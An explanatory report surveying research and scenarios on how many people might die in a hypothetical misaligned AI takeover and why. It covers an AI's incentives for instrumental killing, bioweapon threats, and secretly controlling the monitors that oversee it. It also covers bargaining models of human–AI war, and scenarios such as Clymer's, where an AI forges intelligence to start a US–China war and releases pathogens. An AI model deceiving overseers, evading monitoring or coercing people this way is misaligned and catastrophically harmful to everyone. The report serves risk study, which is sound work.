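# Human deaths caused by the struggle of an AI takeover

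## What counts as a death from the takeover itself?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems seize control of the world from humans. Most researchers who write about the subject study how likely a takeover is and how to prevent it. Fewer have studied how many of the people alive at the time would survive one. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at the AI company OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026. Christiano expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better safety methods, and adds, "If that happens then most people could die."

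That sentence doesn't specify what would kill them. People might die in the fight for control, or they might die afterwards because the AI had other uses for the planet or wanted them dead. The number of deaths, and what anyone could do to reduce it, depend on which of these happens.

### Takeover, and three reasons people might die in one

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is one of the few direct attempts to estimate the deaths from a misaligned takeover, though he calls it "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic. He defines takeover fairly strictly. The AIs must go egregiously against their developer's intentions, with no other group of humans controlling them, and must end up with effectively all power. They must also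 seize that power, which rules out an AI that acquires it by paying or trading with humans and then largely keeps its side of the deals.

Under Greenblatt's definition, a general who stages a coup with obedient AI has not brought about a misaligned takeover, because a human is in charge at the end. A rogue system that does terrible damage before engineers shut it down has not brought one about either. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) describes a distinction between passive loss of control, in which people delegate more and more to AI until oversight stops being practical, and active loss of control, in which the systems themselves work around or against human oversight. Takeover in Greenblatt's sense is active, so a slow handover of decisions also fits the definition poorly.

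A takeover disempowers people by definition, but the definition doesn't require anyone to die. The number of deaths could be anywhere from almost none to everyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes that people often confuse: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which humanity permanently loses its influence over the long-term course of events. Humanity could survive permanent disempowerment and even prosper materially.

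Greenblatt gives three main reasons why people might die:

- Killing large numbers of people could make the takeover more likely to succeed, or help the AI keep power afterwards. Failed attempts along the way could also kill many.
- A victorious AI might build factories and energy supply so fast that it destroys the conditions humans need, for instance by boiling the oceans or taking the biosphere apart for material. This is industrial expansion.
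- The AI might actively want people dead, or want to do something to them that amounts to killing them.

The rest of this report is about takeover deaths, meaning deaths from the struggle for power and its consolidation. These include the killings under the first reason and the unintended deaths that any struggle on this scale would cause. They exclude deaths from industrial expansion and from a goal of extermination, though an estimate of total deaths would include those too.

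### Killing as a means, and deaths nobody chose

Suppose an AI has captured a group of data centres and an army is coming to take them back. If the AI releases a lethal pathogen in the army's barracks, that is instrumental killing, because the AI kills to raise its chance of winning. Now suppose it instead shuts down the regional power grid so that the army's commanders cannot communicate. If patients on ventilators then die because their hospital's backup generators run out of fuel, those are side-effect deaths.

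A rough way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the plan would still work if the victims survived unharmed. The first plan would fail, because healthy soldiers would march on the data centres. The second would work just as well if the patients lived. Moral philosophers draw the same line in debates over the doctrine of double effect, which concerns whether it is worse to cause harm as a means than as a foreseen side effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the standard example of a terror bomber, who aims at civilian deaths to weaken the enemy's resolve, and a tactical bomber, who aims at military targets and foresees that civilians will die.

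Philosophers use the distinction between instrumental killing and side-effect deaths to assign blame, but it also helps in estimating a death toll because the two depend on different things. Instrumental killing depends on how much an AI gains from it, and a capable AI should stop when further deaths no longer help. Side-effect deaths depend on how fragile hospitals, water systems and food supplies are, and on whether the AI tries to protect them. A very large number of people could die this way even if the AI gained nothing from their deaths.

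Side-effect deaths are harder to distinguish from intended ones when a weapon spreads. If the pathogen travels from the barracks to the nearest town, the townspeople's deaths do nothing for the AI, so by the test above they are side-effect deaths. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, use the opposite rule for omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans. They class an omnicide as intentional even if the killer meant to kill only some people and the rest died as collateral damage, and they compare this to the legal doctrine of transferred intent. Their rule makes sense for deciding who is responsible, but for prediction it would hide the fact that most of the dead might be people the AI had no reason to kill. The townspeople are takeover deaths under either rule, so the total does not change.

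A harder case arises if an AI has mostly won, but some surviving humans could still cause it trouble, and it kills most of them to make its hold on power slightly safer. To an observer, this would look the same as an AI that simply wanted humanity gone. Greenblatt counts these killings as deaths due to takeover because the AI lacks total dominance and is killing to keep the power it has. That seems right, since an AI with this motive would have no reason to kill people who posed no threat. But it also means that a death from the takeover itself can be slow or happen outside battle, and that the category could in principle include nearly everyone alive.

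The line between takeover deaths and deaths from industrial expansion is also unclear. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a 2026 reply to Greenblatt, Levin argues that humans would fight back, so industrialisation would be unlikely to kill them while they stood by. If Levin is right, some of the deaths that Greenblatt attributes to industrial expansion would happen in combat, when people attacked the factories and the AI defended them. Those would be takeover deaths, even though the fight began over the factories. Deaths from an unliveable climate would still count as deaths from industrial expansion.

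Greenblatt's definition of "death" includes changing a person so drastically, without informed consent, that they become someone else. It also includes scanning a person's brain into a computer if that person would object on reflection, but not consensual scanning. This broad definition hardly affects the count of takeover deaths, which would mostly come from weapons, infection, hunger and untreated illness. It does affect comparisons between Greenblatt's totals and demographers' figures, which include only biological deaths.

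### Direct, indirect and excess deaths

Most of the evidence on how many people a takeover might kill uses the terms of researchers who measure the toll of wars and disasters. The United Nations' *SDG indicator metadata* (2024), which sets out how the organisation counts deaths in armed conflict, defines direct deaths as those that result directly from war operations. It defines indirect deaths as those that result from a loss of access to essential goods and services, such as food, clean water or medicine, that the conflict causes or worsens.

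Whether a death is direct is a separate question from whether somebody chose it. If a missile hits a power station and kills the people living next door, their deaths are direct even though nobody needed them to die. A death can also be direct when no weapon causes it. The United Nations counts intentional killing by starvation as direct, along with deaths from stopping an ambulance at a checkpoint. By this standard, an AI that starved a city into surrender would be causing direct deaths.

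Indirect deaths can easily outnumber direct ones. *Civilians Killed & Displaced*, from Brown University's Costs of War project, estimates the toll of the post-9/11 wars in Afghanistan, Pakistan, Iraq, Syria and Yemen at 4.5 to 4.7 million deaths. About four in five of these, or 3.6 to 3.8 million, were indirect, though the project says that precise figures remain unknown. A count of direct deaths alone would miss most of this toll, but for practical reasons the United Nations indicator starts with only documented direct deaths.

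Counting excess deaths avoids the need to classify each death. WHO's *Global excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025) defines excess mortality as the difference between the number of deaths in a given place and period and the number expected without the crisis. If a city normally loses 1,000 people a month and loses 1,600 during a month without electricity, the blackout's excess deaths are 600, regardless of the causes listed on the death certificates.

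The measure is a net figure, so it subtracts any lives the crisis saves. During COVID-19 lockdowns, fewer people died in traffic and of seasonal flu, and WHO notes that a few countries recorded fewer deaths than expected overall. The measure also depends on how many people would have died without the crisis, which nobody can observe. Different groups arrived at different totals for the same pandemic partly because they calculated expected deaths differently, and many countries lacked the records needed to calculate a total. After a takeover, those records would probably be in worse shape.

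### Percentages and head counts

Estimates usually express takeover deaths as a share of humanity. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the world's population at 8.2 billion in July 2026, so each 1% is about 82 million people.

The Second World War, including the famine and disease that came with it, killed roughly 70 to 85 million people out of 2.3 billion, or 3 to 3.7%. The same share today would be between 250 and 300 million people, somewhat fewer than the population of the United States. The post-2001 wars described above killed the equivalent of about 0.06% of today's population over two decades. A toll of 10% would be 820 million people, around three times the share killed in the Second World War.

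Many of the published figures are expected fatalities, meaning the average share of people killed across all outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Take an invented takeover that has a 90% chance of killing 2% of people and a 10% chance of killing everyone. The expected share is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 100% = 11.8%,

or roughly 970 million people. In neither outcome do 970 million people die. Either 164 million do, or all 8.2 billion. An average like this is useful for comparing risks, but it is a poor description of what would happen, and two researchers can agree on it while expecting completely different events.

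Most of these figures are also conditional on a takeover happening. Greenblatt, for example, guesses that a takeover would kill around half of all living people, from all causes combined. If the chance of a takeover were 10%, this guess would imply an expected loss of 5% of humanity, so reading the 50% as a forecast for the world would overstate the expected loss by a factor of ten.

Some estimates are conditional on the pace of AI progress rather than on a takeover. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, asked forecasters how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median AI expert put the probability at 10% by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, and at 2% if it progresses slowly. The survey's 10% isn't comparable to Greenblatt's 50%, because it is the chance of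 crossing a threshold rather than an average death toll, and it covers any catastrophe that AI causes directly, including ones where humans stay in charge throughout.

Separate research examines how likely a takeover is. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 experimental studies of traits such as strategic deception and self-preservation in AI systems, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on that evidence. The rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability, and it covers systems available up to mid-2025, which newer models have since surpassed. Such studies provide evidence about whether AI systems might try to take power, but they don't measure how many people would die if the systems succeeded.

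### Where the numbers come from

No AI takeover has happened, so all the evidence on its death toll comes from other events or from assumptions made with varying care. The strongest evidence is measured mortality from past wars, epidemics, blackouts and famines. Even these figures involve a good deal of modelling. WHO, for example, filled gaps in its pandemic figures by applying patterns from countries with good records to countries without them. A larger worry is that past disasters may be a poor guide to a takeover. In most of them, some part of the world was still working and could send help, and repair crews did not face an opponent trying to keep the power off.

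Researchers build models of disasters with no precedent, such as a worldwide failure of electricity lasting months. They can use known facts, like how much food a country stores and how much its people eat, to calculate what would happen if deliveries stopped. But the results often depend on how people behave, for example whether they ration and share food, and researchers have to make assumptions about that.

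Written scenarios can show that a chain of events is coherent, and writing them can expose implausible steps. Critch and Tsimerman wrote theirs for readers who ask how AI might kill everyone. In one, a robotics company at war with governments sends out drones carrying lethal pathogens and keeps the vaccine for its own staff as a bargaining chip. The bargaining fails, and most humans die within months. Humans do the killing, so this is not a misaligned takeover. The scenario also isn't evidence for a particular death toll, because Critch and Tsimerman chose how many people die in it.

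The only direct estimates of takeover deaths are personal ones like Greenblatt's. They are guesses by people who have thought about the problem, and they are useful mainly for their reasoning, which others can check and dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute pools many guesses, which makes the result less sensitive to one person's quirks but doesn't add observations. The panel's written reasons show that forecasters disagree about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into acting before a tenth of humanity had died, and no dataset can settle that question.

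## Why would an AI with no wish to kill people kill many of them?

In the usual arguments about takeover deaths, an AI seeks power because it would help the AI achieve some other goal, and some people are in the way. Hatred of humans plays almost no part. Whether the AI kills those people depends on how much their deaths would improve its chances of success and on what it would lose by killing them.

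### What an AI could gain by killing

Suppose a government is about to bomb the data centres that an AI runs on, and the AI threatens to release a pathogen if the bombers take off. If the government believes the threat and calls off the attack, nobody dies. If it sends the bombers anyway, the AI can either back down, in which case nobody will believe its next threat, or kill people to show that it was serious. In a 2023 comment on a post by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, Paul Christiano listed this incentive among the ways relatively weak AIs might end up killing a lot of people.

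The researcher Carl Shulman discussed a global version of the threat in Dwarkesh Patel's 2023 interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. He argued that bioweapons depend less on heavy equipment, such as centrifuges and uranium mines, than any other weapon of mass destruction, so they suit an attacker with plenty of scientific skill and little hardware. Governments would think hard before destroying the servers of an AI that could kill most people alive, as they would before attacking a nuclear superpower. Patel objected that a government should prefer losing most of its people to losing everything to an AI that plans to take over anyway. Shulman replied that the government wouldn't know what the AI would do, and would be choosing between certain death now and an offer of good treatment that might be honest. He didn't think such a threat alone would win the AI the world, but it could hold off countermeasures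 while the AI built up its strength. An AI might also offer a reward, such as a cure for those who surrender.

Some people are dangerous to an AI because of what they can do, such as soldiers, political leaders, and engineers who know how to shut down a data centre. An AI that could identify them would need to kill fairly few people. Patel pointed out that the Taliban and the Vietcong outlasted a far better armed enemy. Shulman answered that American forces could destroy any fixed position in those wars, but couldn't easily suppress insurgents within their legal and ethical limits. An AI with access to the cameras and microphones in billions of smartphones could track down individual rebels. Without that kind of surveillance, an AI can't tell future resistance fighters from their neighbours. Christiano thought a weak AI might find it hard to make sure humans were no threat without just killing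 them.

Mass death can also help an AI when none of the victims is a threat to it. A country in a lethal epidemic has trouble supplying its army, keeping its AI labs open and focusing on a misbehaving AI. An AI that is losing to a government or another AI might gain from this chaos even if it suffers some damage itself. Greenblatt adds that the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that at least one would benefit from huge numbers of deaths.

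Competition between AIs also affects when they act. Shulman thought some AIs would rather attempt a takeover early than wait for a newer generation to replace them or for humans to uncover the plot. An AI that acts early has to use whatever means it has at the time. Even unarmed people can train a competing AI with different goals. An AI that wanted to prevent this would have a reason to destroy chip factories and research labs, and perhaps to kill the people who know how to rebuild them.

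An AI that has mostly won might still kill survivors to secure its power, and Greenblatt thinks this could improve its odds either slightly or significantly. A slight improvement could be enough reason for an AI to kill billions of people, even if it would prefer them to live.

### The price of sparing people

An AI that has already won would give up very little by sparing humanity. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive through industrial expansion would probably delay it by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He puts the loss at well under a billionth of the resources AIs could eventually reach, which include other stars and galaxies. Christiano's range was a billionth to a trillionth. He calculated that a trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year, and societies spend vastly more than that on things like protecting the environment. So an AI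 wouldn't need to care much about people to spare them. If it valued their survival at one hundred-millionth of everything it stood to gain, that would be at least ten times what it lost by sparing them.

During the struggle, the AI doesn't have those resources yet. It has a chance of getting them, and anything that improves the chance is worth a share of the whole. Take an AI with two plans. One kills hardly anyone and works 90% of the time, and the other kills most of humanity and works 91% of the time. If winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, the lethal plan is worth an extra

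0.91 − 0.90 = 0.01,

or 1% of everything at stake. That is ten million times the billionth it would cost to spare people later.

If the AI cared much more about people, enough to give up a thousandth of the stakes to keep them alive, the lethal plan would score 0.91 − 0.001 = 0.909. That is still higher than the gentle plan's 0.90, so the AI would kill them. But if the lethal plan worked only 90.01% of the time, it would score 0.9001 − 0.001 = 0.8991, and the AI would choose the gentle plan. In general, an AI that reasons like this kills when doing so raises its chance of success by more than the share of the stakes it would give up to keep people alive.

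| How much the AI values human survival, as a share of the stakes | Spares people when that costs a billionth? | Spares people when killing adds 0.01 points? | Spares people when killing adds 1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hundred-millionth | Yes | No | No |
| One thousandth | Yes | Yes | No |
| One twentieth | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Greenblatt classes any motivation to keep humans alive above a thousandth as large. A motivation of that size would be far more than enough to protect people from industrial expansion, but it would not stop an AI from killing them to raise its chance of a successful takeover by one percentage point. He therefore thinks human survival would have to be something like one of the AI's top priorities to reduce takeover deaths by much.

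An AI could also kill some people and leave the rest. If its concern is proportional to the number of deaths, it would consider killing 1% of humanity, or 82 million people, a hundredth as bad as killing everyone. If it cared about all of humanity a thousandth as much as it cared about what was at stake in the takeover, it would kill that many people to raise its chance of success by just over 0.001 percentage points. It would keep killing as long as each further batch of deaths made it sufficiently safer, and it might stop well short of extinction.

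These calculations make some strong assumptions. They assume the AI weighs everything on one scale, but an AI with a firm rule against killing would reject the lethal plan no matter what it stood to gain. They also assume the AI gets nothing of value if it loses. If a failed takeover still left it with more than nine-tenths of what victory would bring, an extra percentage point in its chance of success would be worth less than a thousandth of the value of victory. But humans who had just fought off a takeover would be unlikely to leave it that much.

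The sacrifice needed to spare people is also this small only for an AI without competitors. Christiano noted that in a race between AIs, one that moves a couple of days faster can end up with a much larger share, though the speed makes little difference to the total. If an AI lost even 1% of its final share through a month's delay, it would give up as much by protecting people as by abandoning the lethal plan in the example. Christiano thought conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares didn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thought it would be easier for a single AI to gain a decisive lead.

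### Why weaker AIs might kill more

The more likely an AI is to win without killing anyone, the less it can gain by killing. If it could win without killing 60% of the time, killing could add up to 40 percentage points to its chance of success. If it could win that way 99.99% of the time, killing could add at most 0.01 points, and the AI would spare people if it valued their survival even a thousandth as much as winning. Greenblatt and Christiano both therefore expect weaker AIs to kill more people, other things being equal. Christiano thought that killing most humans might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict, but he called the benefit a rounding error for a very powerful one. He argued that even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources and still face much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from humans.

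A "weak" AI in Christiano's sense has a real chance of beating humanity but can't count on it. Such an AI would still be stronger than the systems of 2026. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that those systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

Shulman's conversation with Patel suggests what the difference might look like in practice. His scenarios begin with AIs secretly taking over the computers that humans use to monitor and correct them, so the people in charge keep getting reassuring reports. In a late takeover, the AIs then do nothing openly hostile for a while. Governments that distrust each other build robot factories and largely automated militaries with the AIs' help. Once the machines far outmatch anything that humans control directly, the military disobeys an order.

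A takeover like this could kill almost no one. Humans would have nothing left to fight with, so the AIs would gain almost nothing by killing them, and the power stations and hospitals could keep running. People wouldn't necessarily be safe afterwards, because the AIs could kill everyone at any time. Humanity's survival would depend on the AIs caring about people at least slightly, enough to keep them alive as industry expanded.

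In an early takeover, the robots don't exist yet. The AIs have enormous scientific ability, but they run on servers that an air strike could destroy. They have to rely on bioweapon threats, cyberattacks and deals with human factions, which are much more likely to get people killed.

Shulman doubts that the prospect of a devastating war would restrain AIs as well as it restrains governments. Nuclear powers avoid fighting each other because both would lose nearly everything they care about. But developers constantly create and delete copies of a model during training, so the survival of any one copy probably matters little to the goals that result. An AI could still achieve those goals after a devastating war if some copies survived along with the means to rebuild industry, perhaps in a few remote facilities. Losing 90% of its data centres might only delay an AI, whereas a government that lost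 90% of its citizens would have suffered a catastrophe even if it won.

The weak point of this argument is that the AI would need the means to rebuild, which Shulman himself calls "a very extreme technological demand". Making advanced chips takes huge supply chains. With today's technology, the surviving facilities would have to be very large, and a compact version would need manufacturing methods that nobody has yet. An AI that couldn't rebuild would have good reason to avoid mutual destruction. Shulman also suggests that AIs that coordinated poorly with each other would have more to lose from such a war, since two factions that ruined each other would leave the bystanders better off.

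### Why not make a deal?

Wars destroy things that both sides want, so two sides that disagree about who should control something can usually both do better by settling than by fighting. This is the bargaining model of war, which political scientists use to explain why most disputes never turn violent. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applies the model to AIs with roughly human-level power, goals that conflict with ours, and the ability to anticipate what an opponent will do.

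Suppose the AI and humanity each have a 50% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of the resources they are fighting over. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the total to each of them, so both would do better with any deal that gives the AI between 40% and 60%. If they fight anyway, the bargaining must have failed. Goldstein concentrates on information failures, where the two sides disagree about who would win, and commitment problems, where they can't trust each other to keep a deal. He thinks both are especially likely between humans and AI.

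In a 2024 discussion, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written a lot about AI risk, gave an example of an information failure. The AI side thinks it has a 99% chance of winning, and the humans think they have a 50% chance. If war would again destroy a fifth of the resources, the AI will hold out for at least 0.99 × 0.8 = 79% of them and the humans for at least 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. Together they want at least 119% of the resources, so no deal can satisfy them both.

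Goldstein gives several reasons to expect this kind of mismatch. There are no past wars between humans and AIs to learn from, and benchmark scores can't be converted into odds of winning a war. Many people assume that AIs will always be docile, so they might put humans' chance of winning close to 100%. Both sides would also have a reason to bluff, and bluffing works better when neither side knows how strong the other is.

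The less a war would destroy, the less disagreement it takes to start one. If war would destroy a fifth of the resources at stake, the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning have to add up to more than 125% before a deal becomes impossible. If it would destroy only 2%, anything over about 102% is enough. Gartzke's *Blood and Robots* points out that the whole theory of war rests on the claim that both sides lose something by fighting, and asks what military automation will do to that theory. An AI that fought with replaceable drones and didn't mind human deaths would have very little to lose that it cared about.

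Even if both sides agreed about the odds, they might not be able to make a deal last. Suppose humans have a 70% chance of winning today, and everyone expects this to fall to 10% within a year as AIs improve. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the resources to humans. The AI could offer them 60%, but it could renegotiate a year later, when humans would have to settle for as little as 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. Humans who foresee this may attack while they still can, and an AI that expects the attack may strike first. Goldstein compares this to Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, which aimed to prevent a shift in power.

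AI capabilities can jump suddenly, which makes the problem worse because it leaves less room to adjust a deal than gradual change would. Some of the things humans and AIs would want to bargain over would also shift power between them. An AI that agrees to have an off-switch weakens its position in every later negotiation, as do humans who let an AI improve itself.

Goldstein's account also covers how bad a war gets once it starts, which matters even more for the death toll. He uses a simple game in which each side can fight a limited war or an all-out one. If both hold back, each gets 0.4, and if both go all out, each gets 0.1. A side that goes all out against a restrained opponent gets 0.3 and leaves the opponent with nothing. Each side does best by matching the other, so its choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

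Human armies form these expectations around obvious dividing lines, which Goldstein calls focal points, such as a coastline or the difference between conventional and nuclear weapons. The lines tend to hold because anyone who crosses them can expect the same in return. A country that bombs enemy cities, for example, puts its own at risk. An AI may have no cities or civilians to lose, and biological weapons can't infect it. Its data centres might be in human cities, where humans couldn't attack them without killing their own people. Goldstein fears that a war between humans and AI could escalate towards total war because there would be no obvious place to stop.

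#### The case for peaceful trade

Matthew Barnett, of the AI startup Mechanize, sees the same research as grounds for optimism. Commenting on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, a 2024 forum post by Chris Leong, he argued that AIs would probably compromise with humans, largely regardless of whether they shared human values, because war usually costs more than trade. Economists often model people as having no concern for strangers, and model firms and countries similarly, yet these models rarely predict that war will be the norm. Barnett added that most people he asks expect genetically engineered humans to trade with ordinary humans, even after becoming much smarter than them. He thinks anyone who believes AI is different should explain why the models would stop working.

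Wei Dai replied that economists haven't settled what causes wars, and that many departures from the simplest model predict war. He worried more that humans couldn't know whether an AI would keep its side of a deal once it was stronger. He expected humans who made peace to lose what they had fairly soon, either gradually through scams and blackmail or all at once. They would consume a lot and produce little, and people in that position have often fared badly, as landlords did after communist takeovers. Barnett agreed that human irrationality could plausibly cause a war, by which he meant a chance of more than 10%. But he didn't see why war should be the default, since humans are already irrational and most live in peace.

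*AGI and War*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues against the comparison with today's world. Conquest is wasteful now because people do most of the valuable work, so killing them destroys most of what a conqueror would gain. That stops being true once AI can do the work. *Freeing Thucydides*, another post there, is more hopeful about commitment problems. It argues that powerful AIs could enforce agreements by controlling weapons and following fixed rules indefinitely, which no human institution can guarantee. It accepts that faster change makes commitment harder, but suggests that it also raises the pressure to negotiate. Enforcement by AI seems promising for rival governments that trust their AIs. It would help humans facing a misaligned AI much less, because it only works if people trust the system that enforces the deal.

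Barnett's argument is strongest when neither side could be sure of winning. As AIs grow more powerful relative to humans, the deal available to humans gets worse. An AI with a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy 1% of the resources has no reason to accept less than 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, of them. The 2% left for humans could still be plenty to live on if it included a share of the resources beyond Earth and the AI kept to the deal.

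The argument also bears more on how likely a takeover is than on how many people would die in one. Greenblatt's definition of takeover excludes power gained through honest trade, so his estimates already assume that Barnett's peaceful outcome didn't happen. Bargaining would still matter during the struggle, because surrender is a kind of bargain. People who expect the AI to kill them anyway have no reason to stop fighting, so an AI that could convince them it would spare them might win sooner and kill fewer of them.

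Goldstein doesn't apply his model to AIs that are vastly stronger than humans. He says it would explain their behavior no better than it explains people stepping on ant-hills, because the stronger side loses less from conflict as the gap grows. One commenter on the forum version of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* doubted that human-level AI covers as wide a range as Goldstein supposes. If AIs pass through that range in a few months, the kind of war he describes could break out only during those months. Another commenter objected that neither humans nor AIs would be a unified party. Goldstein answered that his argument only requires one AI, or several acting together, to gather enough power to compete with human states.

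### How killing could backfire

Killing people could also lower an AI's chances of success, most obviously because AIs depend on human workers. The research group AI Impacts points out that AI systems need electricity, that humans run the power plants, and that "murdering all humans is suicide" for an AI in anything like today's economy. According to The Sociable, a RAND report on extinction risk similarly lists the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers among the things an AI would need before it could threaten humanity with extinction.

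People disagree about how long this protection will last. Ajeya Cotra's *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) argues that a population of AIs able to survive and grow without any humans is plausible within five to ten years. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI and debated her in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, thinks it might never happen. Needing workers also gives an AI a stronger reason to avoid killing everyone than to avoid killing many. An AI that needed a few million technicians could let billions of other people die if it could keep the technicians fed and the supply chains working without those people.

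An AI might also need human allies. Shulman gives the example of the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire, in which a small band of invaders gathered local groups that resented their rulers. Local people made up the overwhelming majority of the army that brought down the empire. He imagines AIs offering advanced technology to countries that are behind in the AI race, in exchange for places to build robots and servers. Greenblatt also thinks that killing fewer people might help an AI keep human allies for a transitional period. A pathogen that spread across borders would kill the allies along with everyone else, and people would have little reason to side with an AI that killed indiscriminately.

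This protection has limits too. An AI that makes its allies' weapons much more effective needs fewer allies. Shulman notes that in the American-led invasions of Iraq, smarter and better-aimed weapons produced a casualty ratio of roughly 100 to 1. The allies might also kill many people themselves. And the protection might fade after the war, as it did in Mexico, where the conquerors gradually subjugated their own allies.

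The last problem is that killing people would expose the AI. While an AI plans a takeover in secret, humans build chips, robots and power stations for it. Killing people would end this help and invite an attack on its large data centres, which are easy to find and destroy. Shulman therefore expects AIs to stay hidden for as long as they can. An AI would probably not start killing people until it was ready to win quickly.

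All of these drawbacks are greatest for weak AIs, which weakens the case that weaker AIs would kill more. An AI that relies on human technicians and is hiding from them would endanger itself by starting a pandemic, and an AI with a robot army wouldn't need one. The most dangerous AI for most people might be somewhere in between, able to survive without humans but not yet sure of defeating them. AIs would spend longer in that position if they became self-sufficient well before they became unbeatable. In Shulman's late takeover they might never be in it, because the robots that would let them survive without people would also make them impossible to resist.

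## What do detailed takeover scenarios say about who dies, and when?

Three detailed stories of an AI takeover appeared in 2025. In all three, an AI releases a disease, but the share of humanity that dies while the AI is still fighting for power ranges from almost none to 97%. Much of the difference comes from what the AI can already do without people when it starts killing.

The writers warn against reading the stories as forecasts. Joshua Clymer, in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, describes his "worst nightmare", in which AI improves faster than he expects it to. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tell the second story in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write in *Resources for Part II*, a page of the book's online supplement, that each choice in a story can seem plausible while the story as a whole is very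 unlikely. If a plot needs ten events in a row, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole plot has a chance of only

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%.

The third story, *AI 2027*, comes closest to a forecast, because its authors based the deadly ending on what seemed most plausible to them, though they say they aren't particularly attached to it. The stories are most useful for explaining why the killing starts when it does and stops where it does.

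### Clymer's story: war, then disease

In Clymer's scenario, a fictional company called OpenEye builds an AI called U3, which secretly develops its own goals. U3 controls OpenEye's data centres, and copies of it run in several other countries. It could wait for governments and companies to hand it more power, but rival AIs are getting stronger every day, so it picks the plan most likely to work, even though that plan is more violent than it would like.

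U3 begins by getting its strongest human opponents to fight each other. It uses forged evidence to convince American intelligence that China will invade Taiwan within three months, and it convinces Chinese leaders that the United States is about to attack their AI supply chains. Then a forged order leads an American warship to open fire. Within two weeks, both countries have used up most of their conventional long-range missiles, and their navies and air bases are badly depleted. U3 had hoped for a full nuclear war, but it doesn't happen because officials are suspicious about how the fighting started. Clymer gives no death toll for this stage.

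Two weeks into the war, U3 releases several engineered pathogens around the world, some of which also destroy crops. (The story dates the start of the war to July 2026 but the release to June, so its intervals are a better guide than its dates.) The United States and China make an emergency treaty, and most countries order lockdowns, but the lockdowns fail. Within a month, hospitals are running out of room, farmland is rotting, and most people who were working from home have stopped.

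U3 then contacts heads of state in their shelters and offers them vaccines and resistant crops if they surrender. By this point 20% of humanity is dead, and the toll is on course to reach 50% in another two weeks. With today's population, that would be 1.6 billion deaths so far and 2.5 billion more over those two weeks, or about 176 million a day, roughly a thousand times the normal number.

Russia accepts the offer. The United States and China ignore it, fire nuclear missiles at Russian cities, and use their remaining conventional missiles on what they think are U3's bases, many of which are decoys. The old armies can't find experts to repair their equipment, while U3 produces more weapons every day. By January 2027, only 3% of humanity, or about 250 million people, is alive.

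#### Which of these deaths did U3 need?

Clymer doesn't divide the deaths by cause, but his plot gives some idea of which ones helped U3. The sailors who drown in the first weeks are probably side-effect deaths, because U3 was trying to eliminate the ships and missiles and would have gained just as much if the crews had survived. The early deaths from disease are closer to instrumental killing, because governments would have had little reason to surrender if the disease hadn't killed anyone.

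Most of the dead are harder to classify. By the time U3 makes its offer, 20% of humanity has died, and another 77% die afterward. Families starving in their basements are no threat to U3, but it has vaccines and crops that could save many of them, and it withholds these from countries that won't surrender. Those deaths seem instrumental as long as a government is still fighting and could give in. Once a country has no government left to surrender, further deaths do nothing for U3, and they are better described as side effects of a weapon that it can't or won't stop.

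Surrendering doesn't obviously save the Russians either, since other humans then bomb their cities.

#### Why 3% survive

U3 has few robots when it attacks. In August 2026, humans outnumber them by a million to one. U3 therefore depends on human recruits, mostly from criminal groups and cults, whom it has vaccinated or given protective suits. They work in its hidden bases, fight for it, and later collect the starving survivors.

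By 2031, robots outnumber the human workers, and U3 could safely kill everyone who is left. Instead it builds them glass domes, with gardens and robot servants, to protect them from the poisoned and warming world outside. Clymer explains that U3 still has "a grain of morality", and that keeping people alive and happy takes few of its resources. As in Greenblatt's argument, this slight concern for people is enough to protect 250 million of them after the struggle, although it didn't protect eight billion during it.

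One reader commented under the story that 3% of humanity couldn't maintain the industry an AI would need. If so, an AI in U3's position would have to spare far more people or delay its attack. Clymer has U3 stock its bases with machinery and computer hardware before the attack, which partly answers the objection, but he doesn't explain how U3 would replace its chips as they wore out. He warns that his guesses are probably "wildly off".

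### AI 2027: the killing comes after victory

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI that waits. The scenario has two endings. In one, an American company slows down and humans stay in control. In the other, the "race" ending, the company fears losing its lead over China, so it keeps using a system that shows signs of misalignment. Co-author Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that people often talk about AI takeover without working out what it would look like, and that a concrete story gives them something to disagree with.

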